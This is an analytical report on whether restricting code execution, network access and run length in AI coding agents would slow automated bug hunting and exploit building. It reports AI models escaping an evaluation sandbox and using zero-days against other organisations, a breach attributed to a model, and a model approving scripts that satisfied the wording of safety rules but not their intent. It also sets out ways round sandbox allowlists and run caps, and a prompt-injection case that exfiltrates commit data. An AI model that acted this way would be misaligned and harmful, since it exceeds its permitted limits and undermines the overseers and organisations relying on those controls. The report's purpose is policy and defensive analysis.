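On buffer overflows, Naptime scored far higher even with a single attempt, though the scores can't separate the effect of the tools from that of letting the model think. On the memory errors, a single attempt was only slightly better, and most of the gain came from repeated attempts, which are useful only to someone who can run them all and see which one worked. The much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing on buffer overflows (0.21 against 0.19 after 20 attempts). PAGENT's stronger model also lost more than its weaker one without dynamic help, so the value of execution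 may have grown as models improved. Two comparisons are too few to be sure, and a strong enough model might eventually need fewer test runs.

Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, first tried having models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet look for flaws in high-risk code by reading it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the results showed some promise but included too many false alarms to do this at scale. In 2026 Mozilla built a harness on top of its existing fuzzing system. Each copy of the model looks for flaws in one file, writes test cases, and runs them to check whether the suspected flaws are real. Mozilla started with Claude Opus 4.6 and later switched to Mythos Preview.

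Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Counting bugs from all sources, Mozilla made 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mozilla attributes the increase to both better models and better harnesses. Nobody has published a test of Mythos Preview on Firefox in which the model couldn't run code.

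Mozilla's examples show what execution was for. To reproduce one flaw, the model had to imitate a malicious DNS server by intercepting the browser's address lookups. For flaws that let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox, the model could alter Firefox's source code so that a component behaved as if an attacker had already taken it over. Both require building and running a browser. Another flaw needed only a very small test page containing a table with more than 65,535 rows, which a model could plausibly write after reading the code, without running it.

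### FuzzingBrain V2 with parts removed

The most informative experiment removed one component at a time. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzingBrain V2*, tested a bug-finding system on 40 flaws in C and C++ projects, taken from the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The system used Claude models from the 4.5 generation, and its work ran in five stages:

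1. A model divides the project into features, such as the parsing of one part of an image file.
2. A second model reads the functions one at a time and records "suspicious points". Its instructions are to report liberally.
3. A cheaper model merges the duplicates.
4. A verifier examines each remaining point and rejects it only if certain that it is wrong.
5. A generator writes small programs that produce trial inputs, and the system runs these inputs against the target. After 15 failed attempts, the generator can also trace which functions an input reached.

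Two fuzzers run at the same time. The background fuzzer explores the whole project from starting files that a model supplies. The targeted fuzzer runs the generator's trial inputs and keeps altering the ones that fail.

The complete system found 36 of the 40 flaws. Sheng and colleagues had marked 12 flaws as hard because they lay deep in the code, other bugs masked them, or they required several inputs in sequence. The system found 9 of these. The times in the table are averages for successful searches only.

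| Version | Flaws found, of 40 | Hard flaws found, of 12 | Minutes per find, searching one code change | Minutes per find, searching a whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 36 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| No dynamic analysis tools | 28 | 1 | 25 | 27 |
| No background fuzzer | 35 | 8 | 24 | 31 |
| No targeted fuzzer | 19 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Without the dynamic analysis tools, the system found eight fewer flaws, all of them hard ones. It found 27 of the 28 easier flaws with or without the tools.

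For example, one of the hard flaws was in a program that looked up the seconds of a timestamp in a table with 60 entries, numbered 0 to 59. A value of 60, which occurs only in a leap second (the extra second that timekeepers occasionally add to a day), made the program read past the end of the table. But an earlier check let through only certain historical leap seconds. The agent spent about 40 iterations on inputs that never reached the vulnerable function, until a trace showed that the function wasn't running. It then began trying different historical leap seconds and triggered the flaw on iteration 127. The source code contained all the necessary facts, but the agent hadn't known which ones to look at until it had the trace.

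The version without dynamic tools still seems to have run its trial inputs, because Sheng and colleagues count a flaw as found only when an input reliably crashes the program, and this version found 28. Those inputs are run by the targeted fuzzer, which the researchers removed in a separate test, so the missing tools were most likely the ones that report how far an input got. The drop from 36 to 28 measures the loss of that feedback. A full ban on execution would have a larger effect, because the system could then confirm no flaws by its own definition and would output only a list of suspicious points.

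The background fuzzer found 21 of the 36 flaws first, some within seconds. Without it, the system found only one fewer flaw but took about twice as long. Fuzzing here mostly saved time on flaws that the model could also find by reading and testing.

The experiment's hard group is small, and the people who built the system chose it. The competition also included only flaws that a sanitizer can detect, which leaves out the access-control mistakes and violations of standards that models find well by reading.

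### What checking costs

The price of a list of candidates depends on how long each check takes and how many of the candidates are real:

hours per real flaw = hours per check ÷ share of candidates that are real

FuzzingBrain V2 recorded 1,030 suspicious points after merging duplicates and confirmed 36 flaws, or 3.5%. If a person needed an hour to check each point, they would spend almost 29 hours per real flaw.

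The verifier kept 96 of the points, including 35 of the 36 flaws. Fuzzing found the other one. (The published counts of kept and rejected points add up to four more than 1,030.) About 36% of the 96 were real, and the time per flaw falls to 2.7 hours. The verifier did all of this filtering by reading. Its instructions list tools for viewing a function, finding what calls it and what it calls, searching the code, and updating the record, none of which runs the program.

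On this benchmark, reading the code eliminated about nine in ten candidates, including one real flaw. Running the code showed which of the remaining 96 were real. Without the verifier, the complete system found only 30 flaws because it spent its time trying to trigger flaws that didn't exist.

Other studies found very different values for the share of candidates that tests confirmed. In *OpenAnt*, Korda and Evron (2026) ran a pipeline using Claude models from 2025 on eight open-source projects, mostly web software. The models flagged 376 pieces of code, a second reading from an attacker's point of view reduced these to 190, and automated tests reproduced 144. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) had the small model GPT-5.4-nano read short Python programs in which two conventional scanners had found nothing. The model raised 394 candidates, and tests confirmed 120.

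Shafiuzzaman, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery*, compared several methods on ten large C and C++ projects. GPT-5, reading one file at a time, reported 1,781 memory errors with inputs that should trigger them, and five of those inputs worked. Claude Code, using Opus 4.6 with a shell and a compiler, reported 430 errors, and 12 of its inputs worked.

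| Source of the candidates | Candidates | Confirmed by running | Checks per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain V2, before the verifier | 1,030 | 36 | 28.6 |
| FuzzingBrain V2, after the verifier | 96 | 35 | 2.7 |
| OpenAnt, first reading | 376 | 144 | 2.6 |
| OpenAnt, second reading | 190 | 144 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano on short Python programs | 394 | 120 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 reading single files | 1,781 | 5 | 356 |
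| Claude Code with a shell | 430 | 12 | 36 |

The last two rows come from different models, so the tenfold gap between them isn't purely the effect of the shell. The test in those rows was also harsher, because a model that found a real flaw but got the triggering input slightly wrong scored nothing.

"Confirmed" also means different things in different rows. In OpenAnt, the model writes the test script that reports the verdict, which is weaker evidence than a sanitizer halting the program. Pourleyli and colleagues used the same model to propose candidates and check them. It confirmed every candidate in two categories concerning weak random numbers. Checking these often meant identifying which generator the program used, which can be done by reading the code alone.

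A candidate flaw may be real even if running the code doesn't trigger it. Of the 394 Python candidates, 208 didn't trigger and 46 were inconclusive. Korda and Evron found that flaws that depend on timing were hard to reproduce automatically, and the logoff flaw that o3 found in the Linux file server depends on timing. The true number of checks per real flaw may therefore be lower than the table suggests.

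A shell makes the larger difference to the other half of the formula, the time per check. In the Python study, one automated check took 33 seconds on average. Each check was repeated five times, so a candidate took just under three minutes and a confirmed flaw took about nine minutes of machine time. A person who needed an hour per candidate would spend over three hours on the same result. A browser or a kernel takes far longer to build and test than a short Python program, but nobody has to attend to the machine while it works. FuzzingBrain V2's model costs were $1,786 for all 40 searches, including the four failures, or about $50 per flaw found.

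People are also a bottleneck in practice. In early 2026, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for flaws, and the model reported its first after twenty minutes. By the time Anthropic's staff had validated that flaw and submitted it to Mozilla, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

An hour per check is an assumption, and the real figure varies with the flaw. An attacker with a restricted product can run the model's test input by hand and paste back the result. For the caption overflow, that might take a few minutes. The leap-second flaw took 127 iterations, which at two minutes of copying and pasting each would have taken the attacker more than four hours. The attacker would also have needed to know which traces to collect.

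### Which steps slow down, and for whom

Choosing which code to search for vulnerabilities depends little on running it. Before using any model, OpenAnt narrowed 64,132 functions to 2,281 with ordinary program analysis, by following calls from the places where outside data enters. Identifying possible flaws doesn't depend much on running the code either, since FuzzingBrain V2 lost one flaw in 36 without its background fuzzer.

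An attacker can also keep fuzzing under a tool limit. The model writes the small program that connects the fuzzer to the target, and the fuzzer then runs for days on the attacker's own machine with no further help. Getting that program to compile is the awkward part. Shafiuzzaman and colleagues had GPT-5 write 281 similar test programs without any feedback, and 228 of them failed to compile. A person would have to copy the error messages back to the model, perhaps several times for each program.

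Confirming a flaw takes considerably longer when the model can't run code. For easy flaws, a person spends a few minutes checking each candidate, so the total delay grows with the number of false alarms. For hard flaws, the model needs feedback after each failed attempt, and a person has to supply it.

Limiting code execution probably hinders exploit building most, because building an exploit often takes many trial runs. The evidence for this is thinner, as none of these studies compared exploit building with and without execution. Exploit building was difficult for Opus 4.6 even with execution. Anthropic gave the model the flaws it had found in Firefox and ran several hundred attempts to exploit them, at a cost of about $4,000. Two attempts succeeded, and only in a test version of the browser with some of its defences removed. Mythos Preview has since done much better.

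False alarms burden maintainers more than attackers. Mozilla points out that asking a model to find a problem takes almost no effort, whereas a maintainer needs a long time to establish that a plausible report is wrong. The sender of a bad report leaves that work to the maintainer. An attacker has to check their own false alarms, but can stop as soon as one candidate works. A maintainer who wanted to fix every real flaw among the 96 points left after FuzzingBrain V2's filtering would have to check them all. An attacker who wanted just one flaw would need about three checks on average, or about 28 if they started from the unfiltered list.

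This advantage shrinks when the attacker needs a flaw worth exploiting. Most real flaws aren't, as shown by curl, where hundreds were fixed and most were harmless. If one confirmed flaw in ten were useful, the attacker would need about 27 checks instead of three. At an hour each, that is still only a few days' work, which a determined attacker could put into an important target. It would be a much greater burden for someone hoping to attack hundreds of programs.

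Maintainers have their own advantage in that they can sometimes fix a suspected flaw without confirming it. Adding the missing length check to the photo organiser does no harm, even if an earlier function already rejects long captions. For larger changes, they want proof. Firefox's engineers told Anthropic that they trusted its reports because each came with a minimal test case, a detailed demonstration of the flaw and a proposed fix. A model without a shell can draft all three, but someone else has to test them.

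## What withholding network access prevents

A bug hunter usually has to run the target to confirm a flaw, but doesn't necessarily have to reach another computer. The photo organiser, for example, also crashes on a machine with no internet connection. So the effect of a network ban depends mostly on whether the hunter can get a copy of the target. An agent can study FreeBSD or curl offline because anyone can download them, but it can only attack a bank's website over the network, because outsiders can't download the site's private code, settings and customer accounts.

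Network access here means access for the commands the agent runs. The harness still needs its own connection to the model. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, Claude Code keeps that connection even when the user sets network access to "None".

### Targets that can be copied

Anthropic got its best-known results with Mythos Preview without giving the model internet access. To find the flaws they describe in detail, Carlini and colleagues put the target project and its source code in a container isolated from the internet and other systems. There they ran Claude Code with Mythos Preview and a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability in the program. In a typical run, the model read the code, identified possible vulnerabilities and ran the project to test them, adding debugging output or using a debugger as needed. It then reported either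 that it had found no bug or that it had found one, with a proof-of-concept exploit and steps to reproduce it.

Carlini and colleagues ran many copies of this setup in parallel and pointed each at a different file so the copies wouldn't all find the same bug. The model had first rated the files from 1 to 5. A file that only defined constants got a 1, while one that processed raw data from the internet or handled logins might get a 5. The copies started with the highest-rated files. At the end, another copy of the model checked whether each reported bug was real and interesting, which removed valid but trivial findings.

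About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. They found the sequence-number flaw that most of the smaller models in AISLE's test failed to explain, along with several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used library for processing video, cost roughly $10,000. One of the flaws they found was 16 years old, and years of fuzzing had missed it. FFmpeg numbers the slices of each video frame and uses the value 65,535 to mean "no slice", so if a frame has enough slices, a real one gets that number and the program writes outside its memory.

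The OpenBSD flaw lets a remote attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections. Finding such a flaw doesn't require the internet, because the program that sends hostile packets and the program that receives them can run on the same machine. Carlini and colleagues also worked offline on closed-source products, where the model had to reason from the compiled program.

For all of these targets, a bug hunter can easily get around a network ban by downloading the code and the libraries needed to build it, then opening the folder in the coding agent. The ban does prevent the agent from choosing and fetching new targets by itself. Somebody who wanted to search a thousand projects would need a script to download them, but the script would be short and the model could write it.

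### Live websites and company networks

The most detailed evidence on live targets comes from XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration tests, in which AI agents attack a customer's running website with permission. Anthropic gave XBOW early access to Mythos Preview, and *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports what a team of ten XBOW experts found.

XBOW's web benchmark tests its agents on vulnerable versions of open-source applications whose flaws have already been discovered. Each agent can take up to 80 actions, such as running a shell command or a Python script, and these can use standard commands or XBOW's own attack tools. An agent passes only if it finds a validated way to exploit the flaw, so correctly suspecting it is not enough.

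With access to the live site but not its source code, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6. When both models also had the source code, it missed 55% fewer. Mythos Preview's lead therefore grew when there was code to read, but because each percentage compares the two models under the same conditions, the figures don't show how much the code helped either one. Mythos Preview also needed far fewer actions than Opus 4.6, though its advantage over GPT-5.5 was smaller. It was expensive, and Ziegler concluded that giving a cheaper model more time could produce better results for less money.

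XBOW also tested agents with the source code but not the live site. Because of how XBOW had collected the benchmark, every flaw in it could be found from the code alone, but removing the live site still hurt performance more than removing the source code did. Without the live site, Mythos Preview's performance dropped a lot, and the other models' dropped more. Agents did best with both. They could find a lead in the code, probe the site to see how the weakness appeared there, and then build the exploit.

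This result would be a strong argument for withholding the network if it applied directly to AI coding products. However, the benchmark doesn't measure finding flaws by itself. Without a live site to show it the error, an agent that identified the right flaw but got one detail of the attack wrong would fail the case. Some of the loss, probably much of it, therefore comes from confirming flaws and building exploits. SecurityWeek's *Mythos Proves Potent in Vulnerability Discovery, Less Convincing Elsewhere* took the result to mean that the model was not so good at finding problems from source code alone. But Ziegler also concluded that Mythos Preview was "extremely powerful for source code audits" and less powerful at validating exploits, which fits the first explanation better.

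A network ban would also take away less than XBOW did. XBOW seems to have compared results with and without a running application, which makes its comparison further evidence for the value of running code. A sandboxed agent could still run code under a network ban. Because the applications were open-source, it could install one and attack its own copy, much as Anthropic's agents did in their containers.

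Some sandboxes block the addresses that a machine uses to connect to itself. The *sandbox.json reference* for Cursor, a coding agent, lists them among the addresses that Cursor blocks by default. If a tool limit made that rule permanent, an agent would find it harder to attack a local copy of a website, and also to test a website that its user was building.

In another respect, the benchmark understates the importance of live access. It contains only flaws that are visible in the code, and Ziegler notes that many exploitable problems come from configuration, deployment choices, or safe components combined in an unsafe way. Suppose a company runs a photo-sharing program with no flaws in its code but never changed the administrator's default password. Reading the code would not reveal the mistake. Attackers usually don't have the source code for a private company's website, so they depend on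 the live site even more.

An attacker whose coding product has no network access can still relay its requests to the target by hand. Relaying all 80 actions in XBOW's budget would take 160 minutes, at two minutes each. That is practical for one valuable website but not for thousands. Breaking into a company network usually takes more steps across several machines, so relaying would take even longer.

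XBOW has an obvious interest in these results. Ziegler calls the importance of live access "the XBOW value proposition" and ends by inviting readers to ask for a demonstration. The company also chose the benchmark and supplied the attack tools. The general finding is still believable, because PAGENT and FuzzingBrain V2 also did much worse without feedback from a running program. Together, the results suggest that withholding network access seriously hinders attacks on systems the attacker can't copy, but only slightly hinders the search for flaws in software that anyone can download.

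### Between on and off

Most products offer settings between no network and full access. Kiro's *Internet Access*, for example, describes a coding agent that can be limited to its essential connections, allowed to reach common dependencies, or given access to the open internet. These settings differ in how much they help a bug hunter.

In Codex's cloud version, only the setup script has network access by default. It can download a target's source code and everything needed to build it, which leaves the agent in much the same position as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's container. The script could also save pages from a live website for the agent to read, but the agent couldn't send further requests based on what it read.

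An allowlist is a list of domains that the agent's commands may reach. For Codex's cloud version, OpenAI provides a preset called "Common dependencies" with about 70 domains. It includes the main package services for Python and JavaScript, as well as GitHub, GitLab and SourceForge, which host a large share of the world's open-source code. With this list, an agent can download its own target code but still can't reach the bank's website. The preset is broader than its name suggests, since it also includes general company domains such as google.com, microsoft.com and oracle.com.

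A package mirror, a server that keeps copies of software packages and is often run by the user's employer, gives an agent narrower access. An agent that can reach only the mirror can install libraries but can't browse GitHub for targets. However, many packages arrive as readable source code, so the agent can still search those for flaws. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* describes a mode that limits cloud agents to the domains the user lists and a few that the product needs. It also describes private connections to an organisation's own package registry.

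Codex's cloud version can also limit an agent to the three web methods that normally fetch information, blocking those that submit or change it. This stops the agent from filling in a login form on someone else's site, but not from using the invoice-number trick from Semgrep's access-control benchmark if the site accepts the number as part of the web address.

Web search is often separate from the network access of commands. By default, Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of loading live pages, and it can search even when its commands are offline. The model can then look up documentation or a published flaw, but it can't send anything to a target.

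| Network setting | Searching software the user can copy | Attacking a live website |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Possible once the user supplies the code and libraries | Only by relaying requests by hand |
| On during setup only | Possible, and the setup script can fetch everything | By hand, with some pages saved in advance |
| Package mirror only | Possible, and the agent can fetch whatever the mirror holds | Only by hand |
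| Allowlist with code hosts | Possible, and the agent can fetch its own targets | By hand, unless the site is on the list |
| Fetch-only requests to any site | Possible, and the agent can fetch its own targets | Possible where the attack doesn't need to submit anything |
| Fully open | Possible, and the agent can fetch its own targets | Possible |

These settings have gaps that a tool limit would need to close. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, traffic to GitHub and to connectors (links to outside services, such as a company's issue tracker) bypasses the allowlist, according to Anthropic's documentation. A user might be able to build a connector that forwards requests to any website. On the user's own machine, Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's domain list doesn't apply to it. The firewall around GitHub's Copilot cloud agent covers processes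 the agent starts through its shell but not connectors or setup steps, according to GitHub.

Developers can also restrict access more narrowly than an allowlist would. Anthropic's GitHub proxy serves only the repositories that the user has attached to a session, and it refuses to download an archive of any other repository, even a public one. This makes it harder for an agent to search GitHub for targets, though the agent can still reach the package services on Anthropic's default allowlist.

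### What the main coding agents allow by default

Most of the leading coding agents start with the network either off or restricted to an allowlist. Their makers' documentation gives these defaults for the commands that an agent runs:

| Product | Where commands run | Default network access |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | User's machine | Off, and the agent must ask for it |
| Codex cloud | OpenAI's servers | On during setup, then off |
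| Claude Code | User's machine | No sandbox, so commands that get permission to run can use the machine's own connection |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | Anthropic's servers | Allowlist that includes package services |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's servers | Allowlist of package services and a few other hosts |
| Cursor | User's machine | Off |
| Cursor cloud agents | Cursor's servers | On, with no restriction on domains |

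Anthropic says that if a Claude Code user turns on the local sandbox, the first time a command needs a new domain, the product either asks for approval or has a classifier review the request. Google's sandbox for businesses that build their own agents also starts with no external network access. Customers can allow access by adding an allowlist, according to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*.

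According to its documentation, Cursor blocks network access by default for terminal commands on the user's machine, though the user can allow it in settings. Its cloud agents have internet access by default and run every command without asking. Cursor warns that an attacker could exploit this combination to steal code.

Users or their administrators can change all of these defaults, though some products let an employer stop its staff from doing so. Administrators of Cursor's Enterprise plan, for example, can lock the network setting for everyone in the organisation. A product's developer could presumably use the same mechanism to enforce its own limit, at least for agents that run on its servers.

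### Why products restrict the network anyway

Products restrict network access mainly to protect their users. When OpenAI added optional internet access to the cloud version of Codex in June 2025, it left the feature off by default. *Codex agent internet access* (Willison, 2025) highlights two risks from OpenAI's documentation: prompt injection and stolen data. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read, hoping the agent will obey them.

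In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a user asks Codex to fix a problem described on a GitHub page. The description includes an instruction to run a short script and report the output. If Codex does so, the script sends the message from the project's latest commit, or saved change, to a server that an attacker controls. With network access off, the script can't reach the server. An allowlist that left out the attacker's server would also stop it.

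Developers' machines hold passwords and the keys to other systems, so NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists control of outgoing connections among its three mandatory protections. This control stops a hijacked agent from sending data to arbitrary sites and from opening a connection that would let an attacker control the machine. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* makes the same case for the sandbox in Claude Code, using the theft of a user's login keys as its example.

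An allowlist that protects users from data leaks won't necessarily slow vulnerability discovery. Preventing leaks depends on who could receive data at each allowed address. Cursor, for instance, warns customers not to allow a whole region of Amazon's storage service, because an attacker could rent space there and collect stolen code. Slowing vulnerability discovery depends instead on which systems an agent could attack and which code it could fetch. Most lists include GitHub because developers need it, but GitHub also hosts a huge amount of code that an agent could search for vulnerabilities.

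Network limits also contain agents that go beyond their task without outside encouragement. In July 2026, OpenAI said one of its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a combination of models, including an internal prototype, that left a sandbox during an evaluation and used zero-days to break into other organisations' systems while pursuing a narrow test goal. OpenAI had used the sandbox to prevent this. In August 2026, it announced its internal limits on network and tool access.

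Even an agent that stays on its assigned target can damage it. XBOW asked models to judge whether scripts were safe to run against a live website, using deliberately borderline cases labelled by people. Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 90.1% for the much smaller Haiku 4.5. XBOW had tuned the prompts for Haiku, so Opus is the fairer comparison. Mythos Preview often approved scripts that complied with the literal wording of the safety rules but violated their intent.

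The Hugging Face breach also shows a weakness in network limits. Sandboxes are software with flaws, and the models that most need containing are the best at finding them. Many common sandboxes share an operating-system kernel with the host machine, so code that exploits a kernel flaw can escape. NVIDIA recommends running agents in a full virtual machine, which has a separate kernel, and enforcing limits at the operating-system level. A coding product that only inspects an agent's commands before they run can't monitor the processes those commands start.

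## Limits on long unsupervised runs

A coding agent with a shell and a copy of its target can carry out a whole search for flaws by itself. A developer that wants to leave both in place might instead limit how much the agent does before a person has to step in. There are several ways to do this, and each counts something different. (Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, in which a model reads and writes.)

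| Limit | What it counts | What it leaves uncounted |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per run | Clock time from the first prompt to the final answer | How many runs the user starts |
| Actions per run | Requests to the harness, such as shell commands | How much one command does, since it can start a script that works all night |
| Tokens per run | Text that the model reads and writes | The hours a fuzzer or compiler spends working |
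| Runs at once | Agents working for one account at the same time | How many more are waiting in a queue |
| Approval of each step | Actions that a person has allowed | Whether the person read them |
| Account quota | All the tokens or runs an account uses in a month | The user's other accounts |

A cap of an hour does nothing to a task that takes ten minutes, so it matters how long bug hunting takes.

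### How long it takes to trigger a known flaw

The best timings come from *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested an agent on 100 Linux kernel flaws that outside researchers had already exploited for a Google reward programme. For each flaw, the agent received the patch that fixed it and a virtual machine running the kernel from just before the fix. It had to write a program that crashed that kernel. It could search the source code, run programs in the virtual machine, read the kernel's error messages and use a debugger, but it had no internet access. Each run was limited to ten hours.

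Almost none of them needed that long:

| | GPT-5.1 Codex Max, very high reasoning | GPT-5.1 Codex, medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reproduced, of 100 | 56 | 47 |
| 90% of successes finished within | 21.6 minutes | 39.2 minutes |
| Slowest success | 33.9 minutes | 127.6 minutes |
| Slowest failure | 70.7 minutes | 299.7 minutes |
| Average cost per attempt | $4.02 | $4.66 |

A one-hour cap would not have prevented the discovery of any flaws in the first setting, but it would have prevented the discovery of two in the second. The longest runs failed, so the cap would also have ended some unsuccessful runs earlier. An attacker might choose such a cap voluntarily to save money.

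Removing the debugger made hardly any difference. At the medium setting, the agent reproduced as many flaws as before, and at the stronger one it reproduced one fewer. FuzzingBrain V2, by contrast, found eight fewer flaws without its dynamic analysis tools. The agents in the two experiments got stuck at different points. FuzzingBrain's agent often didn't know whether its input had reached the faulty code, while the kernel agent usually did reach the code it was aiming for. In all 29 failed runs where the agent at the stronger setting had told the debugger to pause at a chosen line, the kernel reached such a line at least once. The agent had misunderstood the flaw, and using the debugger rarely corrected that misunderstanding. The kernel agent also kept its virtual machine and the kernel's memory checker throughout, so this result is only weak evidence about the effects of a ban on running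 code.

All of this was much easier than finding an unknown flaw, which has no patch to show which lines are wrong and no written description of the fix. The description helped a lot. When Pu and colleagues removed it and left only the code change, the number of flaws reproduced fell to 39 and 36 in the two settings.

Known flaws are still valuable to attackers because a fix often takes weeks to get from the main version of Linux to the versions people use. A limit on run length would do very little to protect machines that don't have the fix yet.

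Timing data for unknown flaws is less complete. FuzzingBrain V2 took an average of 12 to 18 minutes to find each flaw, but the flaws were chosen for a competition. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found the FreeBSD credential overflow and wrote a working exploit for it after several hours of scanning hundreds of files. Most of that time would have gone on files unrelated to the flaw, and that scanning is easy to divide.

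### Replacing one long run with many short ones

If a single run finds a flaw with probability p, it misses with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the o3 experiment on the Linux file server, p was 0.08 on the smaller test (8 hits in 100 runs) and 0.01 on the larger (1 in 100).

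| Chance of at least one hit | Runs needed at p = 0.08 | Runs needed at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 69 |
| 90% | 28 | 230 |
| 99% | 56 | 459 |

The figures in the right-hand column are rough because they rest on a single success. Still, a script can easily make a few hundred short calls to a model. Sorting the answers takes more work. At o3's rate of false alarms on the smaller test, 28 runs would also produce about eight false reports, which users have to test by hand if their product can't run code. A limit on run length is therefore somewhat more effective when combined with a ban on code execution than on its own.

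By the same formula, a cap adds much to an attacker's work only where the chance of success falls proportionally faster than the length of the run. Suppose a long run succeeds half the time, and a run a tenth as long succeeds 5% of the time. Fourteen short runs then have about the same chance of success as the long one, for 1.4 times the work. If the short run succeeds only 0.5% of the time, it takes 139 of them, or about 14 times the work. If a short run can never succeed, repeating it does not help.

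A search for flaws often doesn't need a long run, because the attacker can split the code among shorter ones. Anthropic's OpenBSD search and AISLE's nano-analyzer scan both worked this way. The OpenBSD search cost under $20,000 for a thousand runs, an average of less than $20 each. The run that found the sequence-number flaw cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. The search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were about forty, each cost around $500.

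Anthropic has used the same approach on a much larger scale. In an internal benchmark, it ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. The model caused 595 crashes in the two mildest of five severity classes and took full control of program execution in ten fully patched targets.

### Where repetition stops helping

The formula assumes that runs fail independently, but in the kernel study they didn't. Pu and colleagues ran the stronger setting on all 100 flaws a second time, and it reproduced 52. If the rounds had been independent, two at about 54% each would have reproduced 79 flaws in total, and three would have reproduced 90. The actual totals were 63 and 64, and further attempts on the remaining flaws reproduced none of them.

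The 54% figure is an average over flaws of very different difficulty. The chance of success in a single run was close to 1 for some flaws and close to 0 for about a third of them. Repeated runs help with the flaws in between, but there were few of those.

Pu and colleagues examined 13 flaws that had defeated every version of the agent and for which a public explanation existed. In eight, the agent had misunderstood the underlying mistake or only partly understood it. Three failures came from differences in how the kernel had been set up, and the other two flaws needed events to coincide within too short a window. One of the eight was in the kernel's firewall code. The patch and its description both mentioned one kind of object, so the agent concluded that the flaw corrupted that object. The real exploit corrupted a related object that the patch didn't mention. The agent would probably have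 made the same mistake in another fifty runs with the same prompt.

Changing the prompt or model can help when repeating the same run doesn't. In the study, the agent succeeded on one flaw only with the stronger model and a shortened prompt, from which Pu and colleagues had removed their advice on method. In that run, the agent searched the kernel's encryption code and discovered that the flaw appears only when the kernel picks a particular kind of encryption routine. The other runs had stopped at more superficial code. An attacker can vary the prompt, the starting file or the model for very little money, so I expect shared blind spots to make a strategy of many short runs less effective but still workable.

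Some targets still resist exploitation. Mythos Preview scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times and found a number of memory errors, many of which an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layered defences prevented it from turning any of those into a remote attack.

### Exploit chains and network attacks

Short runs do worse at tasks in which each step needs the result of the one before, such as building an exploit that combines several flaws. Carlini and colleagues describe one that started from a flaw revealing a single byte of freed kernel memory. Mythos Preview turned this flaw into a way to read many other addresses, which it used to work out where the kernel had loaded its code. It then located a block of memory whose contents it controlled and used a second flaw to make the kernel treat that block as an administrator's credentials. The work took just under a day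 and cost less than $2,000. A simpler exploit, built on a flaw that changed individual bits of memory, took half a day and cost less than $1,000.

Neither would fit into an hour, but a one-hour cap might not have prevented them. A half-built exploit is a program on disk, which a new run can open and continue. The new run would lose the record of what the agent tried and why it failed, but the agent can write much of that down before it stops. The cap would then add some rereading and a dozen or two restarts for the attacker. It would hinder people without security training more, such as the Anthropic engineers who asked Mythos Preview for a remote attack in the evening and found a working exploit in the morning. But a short script could restart the agent for them, if the product lets scripts start runs.

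Attacks on networks give the strongest evidence that run length matters. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and places an agent inside with an objective. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first exploration to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On that evidence, ten separate runs of 3 million tokens each would not have replaced one run of 30 million.

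Repeated attempts become effective again once each has a large enough token budget. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts at up to 100 million tokens each. At a 30% success rate, seven attempts would give a 92% chance of at least one success. The model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and its performance was still improving near the token limit.

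AISI's results on smaller tasks suggest that a token cap generally cuts off the longest tasks first, without affecting short ones. The number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly as the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person twenty times as long needs about 8 to 20 times as many tokens. An agent uses millions of tokens on work that would take a person an hour, and billions on work that would take a week.

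Larger token budgets let the strongest models finish much longer security tasks. AISI measured each task by how long it would take a human, and estimated the length of task that a model can finish 80% of the time. For the leading models it tested, which came out before May 2026, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. About 8% of AISI's narrower security tasks, which each test one skill, were solved only in runs of more than 10 million tokens.

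Until late 2025, extra tokens rarely helped, because models lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from mistakes. AISI found that more recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed. A limit on run length therefore withholds much more now than it would have two years ago. But newer models also solve some tasks with fewer tokens than their predecessors, so a developer would have to keep lowering the cap to hold back the same attacks.

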